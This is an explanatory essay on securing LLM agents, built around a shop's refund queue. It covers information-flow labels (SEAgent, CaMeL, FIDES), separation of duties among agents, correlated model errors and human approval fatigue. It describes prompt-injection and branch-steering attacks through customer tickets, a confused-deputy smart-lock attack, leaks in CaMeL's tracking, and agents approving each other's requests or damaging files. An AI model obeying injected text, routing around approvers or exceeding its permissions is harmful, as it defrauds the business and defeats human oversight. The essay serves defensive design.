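Under discretionary access control, whoever owns a resource decides who else may use it. Ana can share her spreadsheet of complaints with Ben or with someone outside the shop. An agent in her session can do the same, so a customer whose ticket misleads the agent could get the spreadsheet. Under mandatory access control, the shop sets the rules centrally, and neither Ana nor any program she runs can relax them. If a rule keeps customer records inside the shop, the agent can't send them out even when Ana tells it to.

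### Secrecy and integrity

In the 1970s, Bell and LaPadula designed a mandatory model to protect military secrets. It gives every file and every running program a secrecy level. Biba then designed a model to protect integrity, meaning how far people can rely on the data, with integrity levels in place of secrecy levels. His rules mirror theirs:

| Model | A program may read | A program may write |
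|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | Data at or below its own level | Data at or above its own level |
| Biba (integrity) | Data at or above its own level | Data at or below its own level |

Bell–LaPadula's rule on writing stops a program that has read a secret from copying it into a public file, even if the program is hostile. Biba's rule on reading keeps unreliable data out of reliable programs, and his rule on writing stops unreliable programs from altering reliable data.

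Suppose the shop gives tickets a low level on both scales and the payment system a high level on both. Under Bell–LaPadula, an agent with a high secrecy level may read tickets and payment records. It can't copy a card number into a reply to a customer, because the reply has a low secrecy level. But it can issue the $480 refund, because the payment system has the same secrecy level as the agent and the refund reveals no secret.

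Under Biba, a high-integrity agent may issue refunds but not read tickets, while a low-integrity agent has the opposite permissions. This prevents a customer's text from influencing a payment, which is the protection the shop needs most, but it also means that no single agent can clear the queue.

Biba also described a looser rule, under which a program may read unreliable data but its level then drops to that of the data. An agent could start at a high level, read a ticket and lose the right to issue refunds. Systems that track labels through an agent mostly work this way.

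### SEAgent

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, present SEAgent, which applies mandatory rules to the parts of an agent system. Each part has fixed labels:

| Part | Labels |
|---|---|
| Tool | What it acts on (local, external or physical); its action (read, write or execute); its sensitivity (low, moderate or high); whether its results are trusted or unfiltered, and general or personal |
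| Agent | Trusted or unfiltered |
| Database the agent searches for text | Trusted or unfiltered; general or personal |

In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. While the agents work, SEAgent maintains a graph with an arrow for every message, tool call and result. Before a tool runs, SEAgent searches the graph for forbidden paths. One rule forbids any path from an external tool with unfiltered results to a moderate- or high-sensitivity tool that writes or executes. In the shop, a path from the ticket reader through the agent to the refund tool would match this rule, so SEAgent would block the refund.

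Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum the user's request requires. They identify five ways an attacker can cause it, which are a malicious user's message, a tool's results, a poisoned database, a message between agents, and an untrusted agent that someone has installed. In one demonstration, a third-party web-search agent had no permission to open doors, so it asked the household's smart-lock agent to unlock the front door, which it did. SEAgent stops this confused deputy attack because its rule covers the whole path from the untrusted agent to the lock. For malicious users, it instead keeps each user's history separate.

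On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. The success rate against SEAgent was also zero on InjecAgent, another benchmark. Ji and colleagues tested untrusted agents only in case studies.

SEAgent raised two false alarms on API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks. Both occurred in tasks that needed three or more tools, and they made up 5.13% of those tasks. In each, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but then anyone who edits a page could try to steer the agent.

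They did not report a false-alarm rate for AgentDojo, where they measured the attacks. The low rate on API-Bank is therefore weak evidence about work like Ana's, in which every legitimate refund follows the forbidden path. If the shop labelled the tickets as trusted, both the refunds and the attacks would go through.

SEAgent is also less strict than a fully mandatory system. It allows any call that no rule matches, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. A rule can refer a call to the user, who may choose to allow that pattern permanently. The four rules in the main tests did not offer this choice.

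### Capabilities and the confused deputy

Labels restrict what a deputy may do after it has read something unreliable, while capability security, which Hardy came to favour, restricts which objects anyone can ask the deputy to act on. At Tymshare, the user supplied a file name and the compiler supplied the authority to write to that file. A capability combines the name and the authority, so a program can't refer to an object in a request without also presenting the right to use it.

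A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file. The compiler would use that capability to write the output and its own capability to record statistics, so it would never have to work out whose authority applied. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on, and typing the file's name would not make the compiler write to it.

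The shop's ticket system could likewise attach to Cara's ticket a capability to refund order 5521, up to the price she paid. If she wrote Dan's order number in the ticket, that would not authorize a refund of his order. The program around the model would have to hold the capabilities, because the model handles text, and anyone can write text that imitates a capability. The program should also make only one ticket's capability available at a time. If the model could use all 40, text in Cara's ticket might lead it to use Dan's.

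### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It also uses the word "capability", but for a tag on a value that records where the value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. CaMeL builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one language model plans and another reads untrusted text. For the refund queue, it would work as follows:

1. The planning model reads Ana's request but none of the tickets. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
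2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from a ticket, the interpreter gives the ticket to a quarantined model, which can return an answer but cannot call tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, with its tag. The planning model never sees it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a policy.

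An instruction in a ticket to refund ten other orders can't add those calls to the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that an injection into this kind of agent can only produce a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. The tags are meant to limit the harm from wrong answers. For example, a policy could block any refund whose amount came from a ticket.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested CaMeL and nine other defences against attacks that a language model kept rewriting based on what had worked. The PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Rewording an attack does little to help the attacker when the policy depends on where a value came from, though someone still has to write the policy correctly.

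CaMeL also reduced ordinary work the most on four of the five models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed.

Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking of secrets. The first occurs because CaMeL updates a variable's tag only when the plan assigns the variable a value. If a high bank balance causes the plan to skip an assignment, the variable keeps its old value and its public tag, although that value now reveals that the balance is high. The second leak comes from a loop outside the interpreter that reruns a plan after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time.

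An attacker would struggle to exploit either leak through a ticket, because the planning model doesn't read tickets. The leaks matter more as gaps in CaMeL's guarantees. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already warned that Python features such as error handling prevent strong guarantees about information flow. A multi-agent version of CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) inherits the problem with skipped assignments.

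Garby and colleagues designed a programming language that tracks labels through every operation, and proved its security properties in a form that a computer can check. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without its policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. They report results only for banking tasks.

### FIDES

CaMeL's planning model can't revise its plan after seeing a result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planner look at untrusted data. Once it does, however, the planner can no longer take some actions.

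FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a secrecy label that lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result receives the join of the labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that still respects all of them:

T ⊔ U = U

{Ana, Ben, Cara} ⊔ {Ana, Ben, Dan} = {Ana, Ben}

Integrity labels can hold more detail, such as everyone who might have written a value or the web origin it came from.

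FIDES checks each tool call against two kinds of policy. One requires an action with serious consequences to come from a trusted context. The other allows a message to go only to people who are allowed to read everything in it. Costa and colleagues combine or relax these policies for particular tools.

FIDES keeps the context trusted by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planner only the variables' names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also open the variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted.

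Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off and none with them on. These counts exclude attacks that only changed the agent's text, for example by distorting a summary. They had also labelled as untrusted every data field that one of AgentDojo's attacks could alter. A shop has no list of the fields that attackers could alter, and an attack through a field that it wrongly trusts would get past the checks.

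The checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed, but hiding data in variables recovered some of the loss in three of the four groups:

| AgentDojo tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

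Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The policies caused other failures by design. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES treats a payment based on an untrusted file as an attack.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this comparison is unfair to FIDES. An agent without such a defence often has to ask a person before taking any serious action, while FIDES needs to ask only when a call breaks a policy. In their tests with the model o3-mini, a basic agent completed 24.3% of tasks without any approval and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1% because it takes the policies into account when it plans. Several of them had also worked on FIDES,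 but their point is reasonable, since an agent saves Ana little time if she has to approve every refund.

### How one ticket taints a whole plan

Suppose the shop uses a basic agent that tracks labels but doesn't hide data in variables. The agent handles Cara's ticket before Dan's. Dan's refund doesn't depend on anything a customer wrote, because the carrier reported losing his parcel.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
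|---|---|---|
| Ana asks the agent to clear the queue | Trusted | Trusted |
| The agent reads Cara's payment record | Trusted | Trusted |
| The agent reads Cara's ticket | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The agent reads the carrier's report on Dan's parcel | Trusted | Untrusted |
| The agent proposes a $90 refund for Dan | Untrusted | The policy gate refuses the call |

Even if Cara's ticket said only that her cup arrived and she likes it, it blocks Dan's refund and every other refund for the rest of the session. The carrier's report can't restore the context's trusted label, because combining trusted data with untrusted data gives untrusted data.

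The rule is strict because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a context influenced a model's output. Software can track values through the calculations of an ordinary program, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes doing the same inside a language model as an open challenge. It is therefore safest to assume that everything in the context affected the whole output.

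Secrecy labels accumulate in the same way. If the session starts with a set of permitted readers R₀, and the agent then reads n items with permitted readers A₁ to Aₙ, the people who may receive its output are:

Rₙ = R₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

After the agent has read Cara's order and Dan's, only Ana and Ben may receive its messages, so it can't email Cara about her own order. If it then opens a fraud note meant only for Ana, it can't report to Ben either. Each new item the agent reads can remove permitted recipients but never add them. *APPA* (2026) formally proves that permissions shrink this way until further reading no longer changes them.

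Computer scientists call this accumulation label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated label creep in groups of agents that divide a task. Any agent that received or passed on sensitive data kept the sensitive label. The label spread less when agents could send data directly to one another, because the data passed through fewer agents on the way.

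Dividing the work among more agents also reduced the spread, but it created more connections to monitor. Five agents that can all communicate directly have 10 connections, while 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. Even the best arrangement couldn't prevent label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels. Their simulation used randomly generated tasks and no language model, so it shows how labels spread but not how much work a real agent would lose.

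The shop could avoid much of the problem by starting a new session for each ticket. Cara's ticket would then no longer block Dan's refund, though it would still block her own refund if that depended on what she wrote.

Software can also estimate which inputs affected an output and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of label creep this way on one agent, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. No attack in that test got past an integrity policy. However, the labels then depend on an estimate, so they lose some of the certainty that led people to use them.

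### When the request depends on untrusted text

Label systems work best when the agent can do its job without reading untrusted data. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on simulated websites, where the user asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent never had to open the untrusted text. Prudentia resisted every attack, needed no approvals and usually completed more tasks than the basic agent.

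Ana's request is different because she wants the agent to act on what customers wrote. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more of the task to outside text. With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups of tasks. Some defences, including Progent, kept the rate at or below 11% in every group, but often by allowing only read-only tools when the user had left the action open. This blocks the attack but also prevents the agent from carrying out the user's request.

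Ji and colleagues demonstrated the difficulty with CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and told it to take her ID from a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, and CaMeL granted access to the attacker. The plan was what the owner had requested. A policy that rejected IDs from messages would have stopped the attack, but it would also have prevented the agent from giving the daughter access.

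FIDES can let a small amount of untrusted information through. The quarantined model can answer only yes or no, and the policy may accept that answer because a single bit can't carry an instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests. In the shop, the question might be whether the customer reported damage in the ticket, and the plan would refund the recorded price if the answer was yes. Cara could not use that answer to change the amount or choose somebody else's order. But a dishonest customer could still get a $150 refund by reporting damage to a cup that arrived intact.

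*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this kind of attack branch steering, because the attacker makes the agent take a harmful branch already in the approved plan. Checking the arguments doesn't help, since the order number and price come from trusted records. A system could also label the branch as untrusted, but it would refuse honest customers' refunds too.

A person can instead endorse untrusted text, which changes its label to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks, which the user can endorse once instead of approving ten separate actions. But endorsement also gives any instruction the user overlooks the same authority as her own. To endorse 40 tickets safely, Ana would have to read them all, which is much of the work she wanted to delegate.

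*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that authenticated records of where data came from could justify less restrictive labels. The shop could have its warehouse staff inspect each returned item and sign a report. The agent could then base the refund on that report and use the ticket only to learn that the customer wants a refund. An honest customer would have to wait for the refund until the parcel reached the warehouse.

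## Does separation of duties work when agents hold the duties?

Separation of duties is the rule that no single principal may complete every step of a sensitive operation. For example, if the warehouse has to confirm that a cup came back broken before the agent can pay for it, neither can complete a refund alone. Accountants used the rule long before computers. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) cites Clark and Wilson's 1987 comparison of commercial and military security policies for the rule's use in computer security. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) gives control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue of security controls as a modern version.

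A company can also give the steps to separate agents. Microsoft's guidance, which Jing cites, includes an example from financial services in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. Ana's shop might have one agent prepare refunds and a second approve them, with the refund service paying only when both have acted.

### Three forms of the rule

Say the shop creates two roles, preparer and approver. Under static separation, nobody holds both. If UA is the set of role assignments, as in the formal role model, then for every principal u:

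not both (u, preparer) ∈ UA and (u, approver) ∈ UA

An administrator can check this from the list of assignments before anyone issues a refund. But if Ben is the only approver and he is ill, refunds stop, even though Ana could safely approve the ones she didn't prepare.

Under dynamic separation, a principal may hold both roles but may not activate both in one session. For every session s:

{preparer, approver} ⊄ roles(s)

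Ana can now cover for Ben. She can also prepare a refund for a friend, sign out, sign back in as an approver and approve it. An agent can switch sessions in a moment or keep two open at once, so this form of separation barely restricts it.

Under history-based separation, nobody performs both steps on the same object. Let H be the record of who did what to which refund. For every principal u and every refund x:

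not both (u, prepare, x) ∈ H and (u, approve, x) ∈ H

Ana may prepare Cara's refund and approve Dan's, but she may not prepare and approve the same refund. Chen and colleagues credit Sandhu (1988) and Simon and Zurko (1997) with showing that separation can depend on a task's history as well as on standing permissions. History-based separation suits a refund queue best because it forbids only the dangerous combination. It needs a complete record of each refund's history, and each approval has to specify the order and the amount so that the preparer can't change the amount afterwards.

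All three conditions compare identities, so the shop has to decide which identities count as one party. If ten copies of the refund agent run under ten accounts, copy 3 can approve what copy 7 prepared without violating any condition. The shop could compare the model and its operator instead of the account, so that all the copies count as one party.

Whether Ana and her own agent should count as one party depends on the risk the shop is guarding against. To prevent fraud, they should, because she could tell the agent to prepare a refund for her friend and then approve it herself. If the shop is worried that the agent will misread a ticket, her approval is a real second check. A delegation token names both of them, so the refund service can apply either rule.

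### What independence is worth

Separation of duties works among employees because two people rarely fail together. An employee who wants to steal needs an accomplice, who may refuse or report the request. If an employee makes a mistake, the colleague who holds the other duty probably won't make the same one.

The share of refunds that are wrong and still get through is:

P(preparer errs) × P(approver misses the error, given that the preparer made it)

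Suppose the preparer errs in 10% of cases. If an independent approver misses 10% of those errors, 1% of all refunds are wrong and get through. An approver built on the same model may misread the same tickets in the same way. If it misses 60% of the errors, 6% get through. These rates are invented, but they show how much depends on the second factor:

| Approver | Share of the preparer's errors it misses | Bad refunds paid per 1,000 |
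|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 |
| Independent | 10% | 10 |
| Same model as the preparer | 60% | 60 |

The approver built on the same model still prevents 40 bad refunds. But the shop may badly underestimate how many remain if it tests the approver on a general set of mistakes, finds that it misses 10%, and expects it to miss the same share of the preparer's mistakes. A third copy of the model would probably catch few of the remaining 60, since two copies have already missed them.

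An approver can also refuse good refunds. *The More the Better?* (2026), which compares single agents with teams on a financial review task, notes that the gain from dividing the work cannot exceed what one agent misses, while false alarms have no such limit. In the shop's case, the approver can prevent at most 100 bad refunds but could wrongly stop any of the 900 good ones. If it stopped 10% of those, 90 customers with honest claims would have to wait. The paper recommends comparing a team with a single agent that gets the same number of model calls, since one agent may do as well if it makes several attempts.

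### How often models share errors

The closest measurement to the invented 60% comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which asked six models questions about medical images and then had each model judge its own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five without knowing which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing each one's errors were, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

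These were small open models, and medical images are unusually hard to check. For five of them, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general questions. The 71% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a large model reading refund tickets, but the preference for a model's own errors appeared in all six models.

Hiding the first answer didn't solve the problem. When Jin and colleagues asked a model to answer the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same answer or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. Their method instead asks a narrower question. It identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the answer from a rival, has the model look for that detail, and bases the verdict on what the model finds. This reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. The shop could similarly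 ask its approver whether the photo shows a crack in the handle, rather than whether the refund is correct.

Using a different model for the approver should help, but perhaps less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The models are old now, but if that pattern has continued, better models may make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common.

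The 60% leaves out the questions that one of the two models got right, so it is not a miss rate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often both models in a pair give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one is wrong. Among four pairs it illustrates on a set of hard science questions, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. The shop should therefore test a pair of models before relying on it.

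A vote among many approvers is a limited remedy because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote often failed to select that answer.

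Programmers have tested a similar idea for decades. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, repeated the exercise with code from twelve models for 224 problems. Two programs fail independently if:

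P(both fail a test) = P(first fails it) × P(second fails it)

If two programs fail independently, and one fails 20 tests out of 100 while the other fails 10, they should share about two failures. The models' programs shared far more than that. Taking a majority vote of five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected from independent failures. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the expected gain.

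Human teams aren't fully independent either. Nogueira and colleagues describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs people had written separately often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adds that Hatton later still found useful gains from combining programs. Models may still be much less independent than people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

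Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran an experiment closer to the approver's job. It compared pairs of reviews of 30 programs and documents that a Claude model had written, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. A pair with one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

This doesn't prove that the difference between the models caused the improvement. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A cheaper outside model scored no higher than the original model did when reviewing its own work. Since the errors were planted, the experiment also doesn't show how well Claude finds its own mistakes. Song worked alone and reused material from earlier preprints that had not been peer reviewed. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of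 the errors, so a second model falls far short of the independent approver in the table.

### Two readers of one ticket

Two different models can still approve the same bad refund if both rely on the same ticket. Suppose 5% of refund tickets contain a false claim that no reader could detect from the text. If every approver sees only the ticket, the shop will wrongly approve 50 refunds for every 1,000 tickets, no matter which models it uses or how many must agree.

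The approver may also rely on the preparer's account of the ticket. Song describes an earlier pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director handled a task in turn. The verifier and the director could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. This is weak evidence from an unreviewed report, but the arrangement is common, and a customer's false claim could pass from one agent to the next in a persuasive summary.

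Giving the approver different evidence can make it more independent than giving it a different model. The preparer could read the ticket and send the approver an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list, such as "arrived broken". The approver would check the payment record, the carrier's report and the warehouse's inspection, without seeing the ticket or the preparer's explanation. Text that a customer planted in the ticket would not reach the approver directly. But the approver would also miss honest details that fit none of the listed reasons, so the shop would need to send those cases to Ana.

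### Agents that approve for each other

An employee who needs an approval has to ask a colleague, who can refuse. Kovrr, in an industry analysis that Jing quotes, warns that agents can in effect approve their own requests "by routing through each other". The refund agent might start a helper that holds the approver role, or send the existing approver a message with reasons to agree. Two agents might also routinely approve each other's refunds. In each case the log would show two names, and all three formal conditions could still hold.

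Separation of duties can fail without any agent intending it, because models often defer to what they are told. In the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents treated another's "GO" as authorization. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) examines the problem in audit work, where an agent estimates a figure and a reviewer challenges it. If the agent gives way to an unsupported opinion, the figure no longer has two independent checks. The record may not show this, because agents that changed their figure worked it out again from the case and usually didn't mention the reviewer. Two agents that review each other may also agree out of deference, and an auditor would see only that they agreed.

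The same agents also changed their estimates when they received supporting documents. An approver that never changes its mind would be useless, so the paper's aim is for agents to revise their estimates only in response to evidence. In the shop, the preparer could answer a refusal by attaching a new document from the carrier, but not by making another argument.

An agent with a choice of approvers can also keep asking until one agrees. Suppose ten approvers each miss a bad refund 10% of the time, independently of one another, and any one of them can approve it. The chance that at least one does so is:

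1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

With one approver, the chance was 10%. Independence helps when all parties must agree but hurts when any one of them is enough. The shop should therefore have ordinary code assign the approver and treat a refusal as final unless new evidence arrives. The refund agent should not have permission to start approvers or give anyone the approver role.

The shop also has to decide what an approver may do when it disagrees. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) finds that a reviewer with the power to overrule can correct a wrong decision or spoil a right one. An explicit menu of actions stopped one of the two models tested from spoiling right decisions, but that model also declined to make useful corrections. For refunds, it seems safest to let the approver refuse a refund or refer it to Ana, but not change the amount. An approver that raised Cara's refund from $90 to $200 would be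 preparing a new refund, which would need its own approver.

### Counting who must take part

The number of agents in a system is a poor measure of separation. Chen and colleagues instead ask which groups of people and agents can bring about a particular outcome, such as deleting a file outside the user's workspace. A group is sufficient if the system's rules let its members achieve the outcome without anyone else. It is minimal if it would no longer be sufficient after losing any member. The number of parties the system really requires for outcome x is the size of the smallest such group:

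m(x) = min |S|, over all minimal sufficient groups S for x

If two refund agents can each pay a refund alone, the minimal groups are {agent A} and {agent B}, so m = 1. The shop has added an agent but no check, which Chen and colleagues call replication of authority. If agent A can only prepare refunds and agent B can only approve them, the only minimal group is {agent A, agent B}, so m = 2, which they call separation.

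They applied this measure to three coding agents, which are programs that write and run code for a developer. They listed 599 sensitive outcomes and examined 13 configurations of OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Some of the results were:

| Agent and mode | Outcomes possible, out of 599 | Possible for one party alone | Who else must usually agree to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks the user | 597 | 318 | The user |
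| Codex, asks a reviewing model | 597 | 318 | The reviewing model |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | Nobody |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan mode | 537 | 537 | Nobody |
| Gemini CLI, default mode | 552 | 79 | The user |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo mode | 552 | 545 | The user |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo mode with model review | 552 | 11 | The reviewing model |

Full access in Codex makes only two more outcomes possible. It mainly lets the agent do alone what previously needed someone's agreement. In Gemini CLI, model review doesn't change which outcomes are possible, but it adds a second party to nearly all of them.

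OpenCode's Plan and Build modes allow the same 537 outcomes, each of which one party can achieve alone, even though Plan mode restricts the main agent's ordinary editing tool. The agent has other permitted routes to those outcomes. A restriction adds separation only if every remaining route to the outcome requires another party.

Some agents can start other agents. In Codex, these inherit the main agent's permissions and approval settings, so more agents hold the same authority. The reviewing model in Codex can bring about 134 of the outcomes without the main agent. An approver in the shop should not be able to act alone in this way. If it could pay refunds itself, a text that misled only the approver would be enough to cause a payment.

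The counts apply to specific versions of these products and show what is possible, not how likely it is. If Chen and colleagues overlooked a route, a system may require fewer parties than they report. They also count a reviewer as a separate party whether or not it is independent or diligent, so Gemini CLI's reviewing model raises m from 1 to 2 for most outcomes in Yolo mode, even if it would approve everything. The shop needs to measure how many parties must take part, and then how often they fail together.

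### An approver made of ordinary code

The second party can be a rule-based program instead of a model. Jing divides an agent's work among four roles. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate checks it against fixed rules, an executor carries out only what the gate has permitted, and an auditor reviews the log. Because the rules are fixed, neither persuasive text nor the planner's misunderstandings can change how the gate applies them.

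Jing tested the arrangement on 313 cases. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent acted directly and 7.7% of the time with the full system. The full system also refused 11.1% of the harmless tasks. Without its operating-system sandbox, which limits what a running program can reach, attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time. The sandbox doesn't approve actions, so a good part of the protection came from confinement rather than separation of duties.

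These results need confirmation. They appear in a single-author preprint that has not yet passed peer review, and the main figures for the full system come largely from a model of how the sandbox behaves. The study also excludes collusion between agents, so it doesn't test whether they could get around the separation by approving one another's requests.

Fixed rules still can't judge whether the cup was broken, so a shop with no inspection report needs another party that can.

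### A person as the second party

Ana can be that party. She doesn't share the agent's model, and she knows things about the shop that aren't in its records. She can phone a customer or walk to the warehouse. She can also refuse a refund because something about it seems odd, and the shop can hold her responsible if she approves one dishonestly. Her mistakes are therefore less likely to coincide with the agent's, as long as she examines the request and the agent can't click the button for her.

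However, her miss rate varies. If she reads carefully and misses 10% of the agent's errors, 1% of refunds are wrong and get through, as with the independent approver. If she is approving her fortieth request of the afternoon and misses 60%, that figure rises to 6%, as with a copy of the agent's own model.

NIST calls this danger consent fatigue and compares it to an attack on sign-in systems, in which an attacker with a stolen password sends the victim repeated sign-in prompts until the victim accepts one to make them stop. Approving an agent's requests by reflex undermines the accountability that approval was meant to provide, because the log records that Ana approved a refund she may never have read.

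The best measurements of how approval changes over time come from software development, where people review code before it enters a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between each person's first tenth of reviews and their last tenth.

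Reviewers who became more lenient also tended to comment less. The changes were no smaller in later months, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period. This looks like habit, but Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality. If the agents' code improved, approving more of it was reasonable. The median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in a queue.

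Users' accounts support the less flattering explanation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. The paper warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust. A product that stopped asking about an action because the user had approved it 20 times might be relying on approvals given out of fatigue.

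Requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. Some reports involved both. Because the paper looked at cases where something had gone wrong, it doesn't show how often approval fails, but it does show why an informed refusal can be difficult.

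*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the work as a whole instead of judging each step. Watching this way is reasonable when the user can restore a damaged file, but an interruption comes too late once the shop has sent a payment.

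Ana should therefore see few requests, and each should need her judgment. NIST mentions approving a "flight plan" for the agent's actions in advance. For the refund queue, Ana could approve the list of 40 orders and their limits at the start. The policy gate would pass small refunds that match the shop's records and send her any that are large or have conflicting evidence. Each request would show the order, the amount, the evidence and who supplied it.

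A dishonest customer could respond by keeping every claim small, so the shop could also send Ana a random sample of the small refunds. It could occasionally include test refunds it knows to be wrong, with payment disabled, and count how many of these she approves. The same tests would work on a second agent, especially if they used errors the first agent had made.

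## Why does the same-origin policy not bind a browser agent?

A second approver can stop a bad refund, but has nothing to review if Ana's agent leaks data without making a payment. Suppose the agent works in her browser, and a ticket links to a photo of a broken cup on the customer's own website. The agent opens that site with details of other customers' orders still in its context. If the page has a form for those details and the agent fills it in, the customer receives them.

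The same-origin policy is a browser rule meant to keep websites out of each other's data. It dates from Netscape Navigator 2.0, according to Ruderman's *The Same Origin Policy*, and the University of Washington gives the year as 1995. W3C, the web standards body, says in *Same Origin Policy* that the rule is meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. Ana can therefore read a stranger's website in one tab while signed in to the shop's order system in another.

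### How browsers compare two addresses

Two pages have the same origin only if their addresses have the same scheme, host name and port. Suppose Ana's order page uses the scheme https, the host shop.example, port 443 and the path /orders/5521. Four other addresses compare with it as follows:

| Scheme | Host name | Port | Path | Same origin as the order page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| https | shop.example | 443 | /tickets/31 | Yes |
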